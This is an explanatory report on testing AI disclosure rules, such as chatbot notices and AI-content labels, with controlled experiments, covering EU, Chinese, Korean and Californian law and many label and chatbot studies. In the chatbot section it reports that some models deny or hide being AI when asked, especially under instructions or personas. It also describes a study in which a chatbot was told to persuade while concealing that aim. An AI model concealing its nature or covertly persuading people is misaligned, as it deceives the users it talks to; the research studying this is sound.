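# Using controlled experiments on people to test AI rules before adoption

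## What does it mean to test an AI rule on people before adopting it?

Several governments now have disclosure rules for artificial intelligence, which require companies to tell people when they are chatting with a machine and to label synthetic videos. These rules leave the product on the market and change the information that comes with it, so they help only if people take in the information and act on it.

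Whether people will do so is a factual question, and researchers can study it before a law takes effect. In a pre-adoption experiment, they recruit people, show the proposed notice to a random half, and compare what the two halves think and do. Agencies that regulate financial products, consumer credit, food and tobacco ran experiments like this long before chatbots were common, and some of the rules they tested have been in force for years. That history gives some idea of how well an experiment can predict the effect of a rule on AI.

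### The rules at issue

The European Union's version is Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, sets duties for providers, the companies that develop an AI system or bring it to market under their own name. They must design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Providers of generative systems must also put machine-readable marks on audio, image, video and text output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers, the organisations and professionals that use an AI system in their work, must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely pass for authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated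 text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must be able to see or hear a deepfake label without special tools, so the hidden mark does not satisfy that duty. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

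Article 50 does not specify what a label should look like. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, offers guidance on design and placement and an optional EU icon in three variants. The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years. So although the duty already binds companies, the wording, the icon and the next version of the code can still be tested.

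The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires visible labels on generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Enforcement began on 1 September 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires providers of generative and "high-impact" AI to notify users in advance and to label realistic synthetic output. However, the responsible ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

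California has several laws of this type. Since 1 January 2026, operators of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company, have had to disclose that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. For users they know to be minors, they must also repeat a notification at least every three hours, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the law. A statute that the governor signed in September 2026 extends the disclosure duty to customer-service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026).

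From 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act required large providers to embed hidden provenance data (information about who or what made a file, and when) in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible label. An amending act, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes, removed the visible option from 30 September. It keeps the hidden data, requires a free tool for checking it, and covers providers of any size. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, gives one reason for the change in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000* (2026), arguing that visible labels create "a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic". Large platforms must let users inspect the hidden data from 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect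 August 1* (2026).

Becker's claim is about how people read a feed in which only some items are labeled. The European Union requires visible labels on deepfakes, while California no longer requires AI companies even to offer such labels. At least one of the two governments has probably misjudged how people respond, and an experiment could help show which.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

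Suppose a regulator is considering a notice for chatbots that answer customers' questions in online shops: "You are chatting with an AI system. It can make mistakes." Researchers recruit 2,000 customers, and a computer randomly assigns 1,000 to a treatment group, which sees the notice, and 1,000 to a control group, which has the same chat without it. Everyone asks about a refund, and the chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer. The researchers count how many people in each group open the shop's written policy to check.

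In the control group, 100 people (10%) check the answer. In the treatment group, 120 (12%) do. The effect of the notice is the difference, 2 percentage points. This is also a 20% rise, since 120 is a fifth more than 100. Percentage points are the safer unit because they convert directly into people. For every 1,000 customers who get the notice, 20 more check the answer.

Assigning customers by lottery lets the researchers call a difference between the groups an effect of the notice. If they had compared customers who chose to read the notice with customers who skipped it, the readers would probably have been more careful people who might have checked the policy anyway. A lottery makes the two groups alike on average in age, scepticism and even traits that nobody thought to measure. The comparison should also keep everyone in their assigned group, including people who never looked at the notice,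 because a law applies to those people too.

That leaves luck. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would bounce around from one draw of lots to the next, is here

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. The usual 95% range runs about two standard errors either way, from roughly −0.7 to +4.7 points, so this experiment cannot rule out that the notice did nothing. With 10,000 people in each group the range would narrow to between about 1.1 and 2.9 points. Small effects on behaviour need large samples.

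Many outcomes are ratings, for which percentage points make no sense. Say the researchers also ask how far people trust the chatbot's answer, from 0 to 10. The control group averages 6.0 and the treatment group 5.5, and the standard deviation (the typical distance of one person's rating from the average) is 2.0. Cohen's d divides the difference by that spread:

d = (5.5 − 6.0) / 2.0 = −0.25.

The notice lowers trust by a quarter of a standard deviation. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. This measure, d, lets researchers compare studies that used different rating scales, but it also depends on how much people's opinions vary. If the same half-point drop occurred among people whose opinions were more alike, with a standard deviation of 1.0, d would double to −0.5.

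### The outcome ladder

One result in the example concerns what people believe and the other what they do. The Commission's case for the chatbot notice depends on both. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission expects people who know they are talking to an AI to take informed decisions and "calibrate their trust" accordingly, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the final aim as "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". Each of these steps can fail, and researchers can measure each one separately. The steps make up an outcome ladder, shown here with invented numbers for the 1,000 people who got the refund notice.

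| Rung | How researchers measure it | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Ask afterwards what was on the screen, or track people's eyes | 600 people see the notice |
| Understanding | Ask what the notice means | 400 grasp that the answer may be wrong |
| Changed belief | Ask for a rating of trust | 250 trust the answer less, by two points on average |
| Changed behaviour | Log what people click, buy or share | 20 more people than in the control group open the policy |
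| Better result | Follow up what people gained or lost | 12 more people than in the control group get the refund they were due |

A researcher who measures only whether users saw the notice will report that it reached 60% of them. Measuring behaviour as well would show a change of 2 percentage points. Both results are accurate, but a regulator who reads only the first will expect the notice to change behaviour far more than it does.

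Some official guidance deals only with whether people notice a label. According to Munch's (2026) summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, companies that sign the EU code commit to placing labels where people will notice them immediately under normal conditions. A label has no effect if nobody sees it, but people can notice a label and still be deceived.

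At the belief rung, lower trust can look like calibrated trust. Calibrating trust means trusting the chatbot less when it is wrong and continuing to trust it when it is right. A notice that makes people doubt every answer equally lowers trust without calibrating it. In an experiment like the refund example, where the chatbot is always wrong, that notice would appear to succeed.

### Where the experiment takes place

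In a survey experiment, people sit at a computer and say what they think or would do, usually with nothing at stake. It is cheap and quick, and can compare a dozen wordings in a week. It measures noticing, understanding and belief fairly well. For behaviour, it mostly records what people intend to do, which may differ from what they actually do. For example, people who say they would check the refund policy may not bother on a busy evening.

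A laboratory experiment takes place in a setting that the researchers build, sometimes with real money or goods. They might set up a mock shop, give participants ten euros and let them lose part of it by trusting a wrong answer. Participants then have a reason to care whether the answer is right, but they also know that someone is watching.

A field experiment randomises the notice where people actually shop, pay, browse or chat. The shop would switch the notice on for a random half of its visitors and examine its own records. This is the only one of the three that shows ordinary behaviour in its usual setting. It is also the hardest to arrange before a rule exists, because it usually needs a company willing to test a warning about its own product on its own customers.

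Random assignment shows whether the notice caused the difference among the people in the experiment. External validity is the extent to which the result also holds for other people, settings, times and versions of the notice, and even a flawless experiment can have very little of it. Suppose the participants in the refund experiment were members of a paid online panel who take surveys every day. They may read notices more carefully than shoppers do, or click past them faster, and the experiment alone would not show which.

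The way the laws are written also makes testing harder. The Commission's question-and-answer page leaves providers to work out adequate measures for the chatbot notice themselves, with the help of guidelines, so there may be hundreds of notices, and researchers will have tested a few at most. Under China's Measures, according to the Chinese text posted by Zhejiang A&F University, a user who accepts the duty to label content may ask for it without the visible label, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. Some of what circulates in China may therefore carry no visible label, whereas an experimenter can label every item.

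### Two ways to check a forecast

The direct way to judge external validity is to compare early experiments with later evidence, which comes in two forms with different faults.

One comparison is with a later field trial of the same notice. If the survey experiment found an effect of 2 percentage points and a randomised trial in a working shop finds 0.5, both figures come from random assignment. Apart from chance, the gap must therefore come from differences between the survey and the shop, such as who took part, what they stood to lose and how much attention they paid. But a field trial typically covers one company for a few weeks, with wording that the researchers chose, so it cannot show what happens once every company must post a notice and customers have seen it hundreds of times.

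The other comparison is with what happened after the rule took effect. It captures everything that happens in practice, including poor compliance by companies and people growing used to the notice. But a law usually binds everyone on the same day, so there is no control group and researchers have to construct one. Suppose the share of customers who check refund answers rises from 10% to 15% in a state with the rule, and from 10% to 13% in a neighbouring state without it. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of 2 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both states without the rule. A newspaper scandal about chatbots in only one of them would break that assumption. So when an experiment and a post-adoption estimate disagree, the experiment is not necessarily wrong.

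How accurate a forecast needs to be also depends on its purpose. An experiment may get the size of an effect badly wrong and still rank two wordings correctly. That is good enough for a regulator who has already decided on a notice and needs the better wording, but not for one who is weighing the benefits of a notice against its cost.

### Which rules suit such tests

Experiments on users suit rules that work through what a person sees and does, such as chatbot notices, deepfake labels and South Korea's advance notices. They also suit California's reminder for minors. Researchers could compare intervals of one, three and six hours, although observing the effect over months of use would take a long trial. Even the legal thresholds depend partly on perception. The European duty lapses where it is obvious that the system is an AI, and the Californian ones arise where a reasonable person would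 be misled. Researchers can measure what share of people mistake a given chatbot for a human, but a court or regulator has to decide how large a share makes the mistake reasonable.

Experiments on people can test only part of a rule about hidden marks. They can show whether people open the free checking tool and understand its answer, but engineers have to test whether a mark survives compression or cropping.

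Other duties change nothing that users see. South Korea's Act may also require risk assessment and mitigation for very large systems, with one criterion being the use of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Rules on how a developer protects a model from theft are similar. Any benefit would come from preventing accidents, which an experiment on users would not detect. Randomising the developers would not help much either. If ten developers were under the duty and ten were not, and the duty halved each company's yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, the two groups would average 0.1 and 0.2 accidents a year. It would take more than a century to tell those rates apart. Evidence on duties like these has to come from security tests, audits and incident reports.

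## Do labels on AI-generated content work as the rules assume?

The European Commission tested its label for AI content on users before releasing it on 10 June 2026. The label is a set of three icons built around the letters "AI". One shows the letters alone, one adds "generated" for content that AI made entirely, and one adds "modified" for existing material that someone altered with AI. According to the Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*, "performance improved across all measures" when a text label such as "modified" accompanied the basic icon.

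According to the EU code, which contains the icons, the testers surveyed people in several Member States about how authentic the content seemed, whether they noticed, recognised and understood the icon, and how far they trusted it. People noticed all the designs easily, and the versions with a word did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. That is a narrower result than "all measures", since it leaves out authenticity and trust. The drafters wrote that the findings and method would be published, but as of early December 2026 no report giving the sample size, study design or any figures appears to be available. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the word helped, or whether any participants saw the same content without an icon.

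The Commission has been more open about its testing of waste-sorting labels. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the results of an experiment with 11,096 people in eleven Member States. People who had the prototype labels sorted 42.6% of items correctly, compared with 32.7% for people without them. A comparable test of an AI icon would measure how many more people can tell a generated video from a real one, and what they then believe about the event it shows. Most of the published evidence on those questions comes from university researchers.

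### Noticing and understanding

AI labels do better at getting noticed than at producing other outcomes, at least in experiments. In its review of earlier work, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of ten label designs by Gamage and colleagues. All ten led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but the design affected how much they trusted the label itself.

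Experiments overstate how well labels work at this step, because participants look at a few posts and expect questions about them. Real platforms may also put the label in a different place than the experiment did. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how four large platforms label AI content, found that TikTok and X sometimes show the label only in a post's description.

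How people understand a label depends heavily on its wording. Epstein and colleagues found that people correctly linked terms such as "AI Generated" with content made by AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. The EU icons avoid both words, even though the legal duty for images, audio and video applies only to deepfakes.

People can also understand "AI-generated" correctly and still misjudge how much the AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people doubted headlines labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed AI had produced the whole text without human help. Adding the words "generated" and "modified" to the EU icons could reduce this mistake. The version with these words did best in the Commission's tests, but companies that sign the code have to show only the letters "AI".

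Labels help with some content. In a submission to the group that drafted the code, the Dutch researchers of AlgoSoc cite a study in which labels on AI-made video parodies of politicians improved viewers' comprehension. That makes sense, since viewers cannot follow a parody if they think it is a real recording.

### What a label does to an ordinary news article

The evidence on belief that generalises best comes from Britain. Most experiments on AI labels recruit volunteers from online panels, and their results vary a good deal. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) suspected that the use of volunteers was part of the reason. Their study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a survey company's panel, recruited from randomly drawn postal addresses. The 3,861 adults in the study were reasonably representative of the British public.

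All participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen regardless of work, laid out to resemble a BBC News page. For a randomly chosen half, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round icon with the letters "AI". The text was otherwise identical. The researchers then asked participants four questions.

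| Outcome | Scale | Effect of the label | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate the article is | 5 points | −0.163 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.096 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.022 | No (p = 0.616) |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5 points | −0.014 | No (p = 0.742) |

The drop in perceived accuracy is real but small, about what would result if one reader in six rated the article one step lower and the rest did not change their ratings.

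Support for basic income hardly moved. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.044, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.11 points to a rise of about 0.06. The sample was therefore large enough to show that any effect was very small. This result doesn't support the hope that labels will protect the public from persuasive AI text. It is more reassuring for a health ministry that drafts leaflets with AI and worries that a label would make them less persuasive.

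It is less clear how much of this carries over to the European rule. The label came after the article, whereas the code asks signatories to put it at the top of a text or near the headline, where it might affect how people read the whole text. The label in the experiment also named ChatGPT, so some of the effect may reflect what people think of that product. People also read only one article on one subject, and read it only once.

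The survey's date also matters, because Wang and colleagues ran it in mid-2024, when 53% of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or did not know. Before reading the article, a random half of the whole sample read a short, neutral explanation of the technology. The reported figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points among people who had read the explanation and 0.24 among people who had not. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that drawing attention to AI would make the label's effect larger. After seeing the results, they attributed part of the drop to unfamiliarity with the technology. If so, the same experiment would probably find a smaller drop now.

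### A generated picture can illustrate a true story

Accuracy ratings for one article cannot show whether a label makes people better at judging accuracy, because a claim can be true or false however the accompanying picture was made. A newspaper may illustrate a correct report with a generated image, and a hoaxer may attach a genuine old photograph to a lie.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues, mainly at the CISPA research centre and Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, built their experiment around this distinction. They showed 1,354 people from the United States and Europe simulated news posts, each pairing a short true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image, in all four combinations. One example, which the researchers reproduce in CASA's *AI Labels in Practice*, is a generated picture of a giant octopus on a beach with a false claim attached. Participants judged whether the claims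 were true.

The study covered four combinations of true or false claims with generated or human-made images, and the labels did what lawmakers hope for in one of them. People believed false claims less when they came with labelled generated images. But they also became more hesitant about true claims with labelled generated images, and they fell more easily for false claims with human-made images, which carried no label. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, CISPA's own account of the study (Koltermann, 2026), reports that on balance the labels made participants worse at telling true claims from false ones.

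This is the same problem as with the refund chatbot that is always wrong. Wittenberg and colleagues had earlier found that labels reduced belief in posts with AI-generated images, but every post in their experiment was both AI-generated and misleading, so any drop in belief counted as a success. The German team could see what the same label did to other posts only because it added true claims and real photographs. Similarly, in two experiments, warnings about deepfake videos made viewers more sceptical of the videos whether or not they were deepfakes, since viewers could not tell the difference.

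Before the survey, the team also held five focus groups with 18 people in total. Participants worried about missing and mistaken labels, but they generally thought labels would help them spot generated images and avoid deception, and most supported introducing labels. A consultation that only asked the public for its opinion would have recorded approval.

The label in the EU code is meant to show that content is of artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. But participants in these experiments took the label as a reason to doubt content and its absence as a reason to trust it, which is understandable when people see such labels only in discussions of fakes.

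### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

One response would be to warn people when content may mislead them. Wittenberg and colleagues call such warnings, for example "Misleading", harm-based labels. They distinguish these from process-based labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how someone made the content. The EU icons are purely process-based.

AI-origin labels and harm labels both reduced belief in misleading posts, according to a summary of the research by LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*. Labels that gave only a post's AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to like or share it. Harm labels, and labels that combined the two messages, did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation. So if a government wants to slow the spread of deceptive posts, the results support using wording that the European rule does not require.

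But harm labels are much harder to apply at scale. Software can read a hidden mark in a file and conclude that an AI tool produced it, but somebody has to examine a claim before calling it misleading, which takes time and invites dispute. Mistakes are also more serious. Hameleers and Marquart, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found that maliciously attaching a misinformation label to authentic content can lower its credibility. A government that could label real footage of a protest "misleading" could use that power to discredit it. A wrong "AI" label can do similar harm, but people can at least check it against the file's history.

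Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that deepfake videos continued to influence viewers despite transparency warnings. For a regulator, viewers' high scores on understanding a label are therefore weak evidence that the video no longer influences them.

### The posts that carry no label

In the German experiment, false claims gained credibility when the image had no label. Psychologists already knew this pattern from fact-checking, where Pennycook and colleagues called it the implied truth effect. Once some headlines carry a misinformation tag, people trust the untagged ones more because they assume those have passed a check. With AI labels, people take a missing label to mean that a person made the image, and therefore that what it shows happened. Senator Becker gave this effect as a reason for removing the visible-label option from California's law.

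How much it matters depends on coverage, and a little algebra shows why. Take false posts with generated images. Let b be the number of percentage points by which a label lowers belief in a post that carries it, c the number by which the presence of labels elsewhere raises belief in a post without one, and L the share of these posts that get a label. The average change in belief is then

−L × b + (1 − L) × c.

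Suppose a label lowers belief in a generated post by 10 points (b), but labeling some posts raises belief in the unlabeled generated ones by 3 points (c). If every generated post has a label, average belief in them falls by 10 points. If only a third do, it falls by about 1.3 points. When the labeled share is below c / (b + c), which is 23% here, the labels do net harm because average belief rises.

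False posts with genuine photographs make the overall effect of labels worse, because they never get an AI label and belief in them always rises by the 3 points. If a feed contains equal numbers of these posts and false posts with generated images, labels have to reach 46% of the generated ones before they lower belief in false posts overall. If labels reach only a third, they raise it by nearly a point. This calculation leaves out the true posts with generated images that people wrongly come to doubt.

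Platforms leave much AI-generated content unlabelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in 2026, using search words such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and had experts examine 500 of them. Of the deepfakes that the experts identified on sensitive topics, 33% carried a label from the platform. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers also uploaded new content from ten popular AI tools, with the standard machine-readable marks. The platforms labelled 61% of those uploads and often removed the marks afterwards.

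The 33% is a rough estimate because it comes from a keyword search and a few hundred posts. Some of the posts also predated the European duties that began in August. Even trained coders with a detailed rulebook disagreed on whether a post counted as a deepfake in about one case in six. Still, earlier audits had similar results. In June 2025, AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content in top TikTok search results and on less than a quarter of it on Instagram.

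Better enforcement would raise the figure, but the European rule deliberately exempts some content, so labelling will be partial even if every company obeys. The visible-label duty does not apply to people who post in a purely personal capacity, and Rijsbosch and colleagues think this could exempt a large share of social media users. Generated images that do not count as deepfakes need no visible label either.

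The experiments support Becker's premise that people read something into a missing label, but they don't show that California's choice is better. A feed with no visible labels avoids the harm but also loses the benefit, and the balance depends on b, c and L. Auditors can measure L, the share of posts with labels. Measuring b and c requires experiments that randomly vary this share, say between 20%, 50% and 90%, because c probably grows as people get used to seeing labels and start to expect them. Labelling every generated image correctly would test a policy that no government has managed to put in place.

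### Who pays for disclosure

Labels affect people who post AI-generated content as well as people who view it, and those who post it can often avoid the label.

LeeYouk reports that Schilke and Reimann found, across 13 experiments, that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The mandatory result matters most for regulation, because a law requiring everyone to disclose might be expected to reduce the loss of trust by no longer singling anyone out.

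If labels lower trust, honest people have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. LeeYouk interviewed a creator of finance content for Instagram who had used AI to extend images to fit a page layout. The creator had not disclosed this, partly for fear that viewers would see an AI label, assume that AI had made the entire post and scroll past. This is one interview, but Altay and Gilardi measured the same assumption in readers.

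Survey experiments on viewers don't measure this reaction, because a computer decides which posts carry the label and nobody can hide anything. Under a real rule, the size of the penalty affects how many people comply, and so it affects L. A more alarming label might do better in the laboratory because it lowers belief in each post that carries it, but do worse in practice because fewer people would apply it. Automatic labels reduce the problem, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms now apply a larger share of the labels themselves than in earlier audits. But automatic labelling relies on hidden marks, which somebody who wants to avoid a label can remove.

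### A rule with money at stake

Crowdfunding offers a rare chance to compare what people say about AI disclosure with what they do with their own money. On Kickstarter, people pledge money to projects that do not exist yet. Since 29 August 2023, the site has required creators to state how they use AI, and it displays their answers in a "Use of AI" section on each project's page.

Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, analysed 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the change. They used difference-in-differences, counting projects whose title or description contained AI-related terms as affected and all other projects as the comparison group. The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the rule. Afterwards, the AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and drew 23.9% fewer backers than they would have if they had kept pace with the others.

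These effects are very large compared with a sixth of a point on a survey scale, but disclosure may not have caused all of them. Much else changed in AI that year. If backers grew tired of AI projects, or if cheap tools brought in a wave of weaker ones, the estimated effect of the rule would include that.

The keywords picked out about 15% of all projects. If that share was the same after the rule, they picked out about 3,060 of the 20,514 later projects, yet only 1,220 projects carried a disclosure. More than half of the "affected" projects apparently had no statement that could have put anyone off. For disclosure alone to produce the average decline, projects that did disclose would have had to lose more than 70% of their funding, so it seems more likely that something else caused part of the decline. The direction of the effect is believable and fits what Schilke and Reimann found, but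 39.8% is better read as an upper estimate of a label's effect.

Wang and Liang then ran four scenario experiments on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They took real Kickstarter disclosures and used a language model to reverse one feature of each: how much of the work AI did, how specific the explanation was, how personal and sincere it sounded, or how enthusiastic it was. Each participant read a version and said how willing they would be to pledge. People were more willing when AI had done less, when the explanation was specific and when it sounded sincere, but less willing when it sounded very enthusiastic. The field data had shown the same pattern for all four features.

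This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use quick online experiments to choose between wordings, but it is weaker than a true forecast because the researchers designed the experiments to supplement the field analysis. The Kickstarter wording results also compare creators who chose to write differently, and a creator who writes a careful disclosure may run a better project in other ways. More importantly, every participant in the experiments saw some kind of disclosure, so the experiments could not have predicted how much money AI projects would lose under the rule, which is what a regulator deciding whether to adopt such a rule would most want to know.

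### Why there is so little evidence from real feeds

Nothing as direct exists for social media, mainly because only a platform can randomise the labels in its own feed. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a paper on methods for studying social media, describes the two usual substitutes. Researchers can build an imitation feed, ask people to browse it as they normally would, and randomise which posts carry warnings. They can then observe real clicks and shares, but participants have no friends or reputation there. They can also work on the live platform with the tools any user has, such as posts, replies, messages and advertisements. Users then behave naturally, often without knowing about the study, but the researchers have little control over who sees what.

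Findings on engagement are mixed. Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs and found that none changed how much people said they would engage with posts. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels disclosing only AI origin had little effect. Two studies from 2026, by Carney, Riveros and Tully and by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, found that engagement with labelled posts can decline. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom Wang and Liang cite, found that disclosure on short-video platforms can make people more willing to engage when they think the AI is capable.

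Differences in content may explain part of this. People may enjoy a clever effect in a short video they watch for fun, but when they read about a war, they want to know whether the events happened. The studies also use the same name for different measures, from stated intentions to actual clicks. A platform could settle much of the disagreement by turning off its label for a random 1% of users for a month and publishing the result. It would have to weigh that against the risk of deceiving those users, and in Europe it would need to keep labels on deepfakes where the law requires them.

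### Details that open on a click

The label "AI" is crude, and one possible remedy is an interactive layer under the icon where people could find out what the AI changed in a picture. The EU code's drafters want a task force to explore this.

LeeYouk built a working version for a social media feed. Creators could attach the original image, the instructions they gave the AI, their reasons for using it and an outline of the areas it altered. Viewers could open these details, see the creator's history of disclosures, and blur the generated parts. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers consulted the details and reported becoming more aware of pictures that AI had only partly edited. But viewers who liked the disclosure did not consistently trust what the picture showed.

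For a picture of a war, that is arguably the right response. An accurate record of how someone made an image is not evidence that the event happened, and participants in the larger experiments with plain labels tended to confuse the two. But the study had 30 participants, so it can only suggest that more detail helps people distinguish them.

Larger tests have produced conflicting results on how much detail to offer. In an experiment on news that LeeYouk reviews, long disclosures about AI use, human oversight and accountability led more people to check sources. They also lowered trust and subscriptions, although participants said they preferred the detail. On Kickstarter, specific explanations attracted money. One plausible reason is that backers have to judge a creator's competence and see a precise account as evidence of it, while a long explanation makes newspaper readers wonder what went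 wrong. Wording that works in one market may fail in another, and a newspaper that relied on readers' stated preferences would have misjudged the effect on subscriptions.

Information behind the icon can help only people who open the panel. LeeYouk cannot show how many people scrolling through a feed would do so unprompted, because it recruited viewers to examine posts closely.

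## What happens when a chatbot has to say it is a machine?

How much a chatbot notice can change depends largely on whether users already have a good idea that they are talking to a machine. They may well have one, whereas a label on a picture often tells viewers something they could not otherwise know.

### Four ways to give notice

The simplest notice is one line at the start of the conversation, which companies can use to meet Article 50. It lets people decide whether to go on, and how much to believe or reveal. Legislators have required companion chatbots to repeat the notice at intervals during long conversations, hoping to weaken users' attachment or get them to take a break. A persistent mark, such as a banner, keeps the fact in view without interrupting the conversation and reaches people who skipped the opening line.

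The remaining form of disclosure is a truthful answer when somebody asks. It addresses doubt as it arises and bothers nobody else, but it depends on people asking. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by UK government researchers, surveyed a representative sample of 503 British people and found that 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries short scenarios and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the responses asked directly. Others asked personal questions or set the speaker a task, and 37% made no attempt to find out.

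Chatbots often don't disclose that they are AI even when asked directly. When the researchers put such questions to 17 text models, between 8% and 92% of replies disclosed it, depending on the model. A single instruction to suppress disclosure lowered the rate to below 30% even for the best performers. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that a longer description of the character a model should play also reduced disclosure, even without any instructions about identity. Companion apps are built around such characters, so a regulator who relies on this form of disclosure rule has to test the chatbots as well as the users.

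### The sales calls of 2019

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known experiment on an opening disclosure. A financial services company telephoned more than 6,200 customers about renewing loans, and the researchers randomly assigned the customers to six groups. Proficient salespeople called one group and inexperienced salespeople called another. A chatbot called the other four. It told one group that it was a chatbot before the conversation, told two groups at different later points, and never told the last group. All the calls followed a tight script.

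When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew kept their calls short and rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

The customers in this experiment had real money at stake and did not know that anyone was studying them, which makes it much stronger evidence than most research on AI notices. But both the chatbot and its customers' expectations predate modern language models. Luo and colleagues found that people with previous experience of AI minded the disclosure less, which suggests the effect would have shrunk as more people gained such experience.

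Later field evidence suggests the same, though none of it repeats the experiment. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform to different versions of an automated call offering work. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine. The manuscript number dates from 2022, so this chatbot probably also predates the current generation.

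A vendor ran the largest trial of sales agents built on language models. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested his company's agent on 100 websites, where it introduced itself with "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On the 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the agent bought or booked, against 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. If the notice still cut sales by four fifths, about 55% of the agent's visitors would have had to buy or book without it, five times the rate for human staff, which is hard to believe.

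That is an indirect argument, because no group saw the agent without the line. The figures also cover only people who sent a message, so they leave out anyone who decided not to chat because of the words "AI shopping assistant". And opening a chat window on a shop's website differs from answering an unexpected call about a loan.

Notices can still reduce attention when people did not expect an AI. In a field experiment with 1.8 million consumers, *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* found that telling people a virtual influencer (a computer-generated character who promotes products) was artificial reduced clicks on links. The reduction was larger for the most realistic characters.

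### What a company can do around the notice

Luo and colleagues recommend disclosing late to protect sales, but a notice that comes after the customer has decided cannot inform the decision.

Xu and colleagues found another remedy in adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech. Drivers became more likely to respond, talked for longer and showed more interest in accepting an order, even when the chatbot disclosed its identity. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, similarly advises companies to disclose the chatbot's identity before the conversation begins, then use emojis, humour and personalisation to keep the customer's trust.

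A company can do all of this and still comply with a rule that requires one line of disclosure at the start. So a regulator who tested the line on a plain-sounding chatbot would overestimate its effect once companies have redesigned the voice around it. Adding a group that hears the line followed by the most human-sounding speech the company can produce would give a more realistic estimate.

### When people already know

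*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a European-style notice in live conversations with a language model. In the last week of July 2026, days before Article 50 began to apply, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

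A control group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU-style "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

| Group | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label and banner | 13.1 points |
| AI label, banner and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

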